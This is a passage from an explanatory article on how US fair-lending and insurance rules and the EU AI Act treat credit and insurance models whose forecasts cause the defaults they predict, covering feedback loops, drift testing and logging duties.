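American fair-lending law also covers some neutral-looking rules that produce unequal prices, though in November 2025 the federal consumer-finance regulator moved to drop claims against such rules from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for the unequal prices. A self-fulfilling forecast complicates this standard, because a borrower charged 121.5% really is a bad risk at that rate.

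State laws typically say that rates for car and home insurance must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A regulator that compares premiums with claims would eventually notice if a discount had made drivers safer and left the remaining premiums too high, but these laws don't require anyone to find the cause. Unfair discrimination usually means charging different premiums for the same risk, so setting premiums at random could break the law unless a regulator approved the experiment. An insurer could more safely randomise which customers it invites to have their driving monitored.

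States have added rules about insurers' use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and about half the states had issued versions of it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI and test for errors, bias and model drift (a decline in accuracy as conditions change). Colorado requires life insurers to guard against unfair discrimination from outside data and algorithms, and extended that regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025. New York issued similar guidance in 2024. A test for drift might pick up a change that the forecasts had caused, but none of these rules calls for insurers to look for one.

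The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Car insurance isn't on the list. The duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay.

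Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. This would cover a lender that retrains its model on defaults its own rates have caused, at least where this creates a bias. It wouldn't clearly cover the first year of the invented loan, when the lender states default probabilities of 7.2% and 9.3%, because no output has yet returned to the model. The provision doesn't cover a model that never retrains, no matter how many defaults its forecasts cause.

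Other parts of the Act would at least produce useful records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that use them must keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A lender that makes three-year loans would have to keep its logs much longer to compare forecasts with outcomes. Lenders and insurers that use Annex III systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess the risks of harm to the people affected. A lender could include the risk that its own prices cause defaults. The detailed technical standards are late. As of October, European Parliament Research counted one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.
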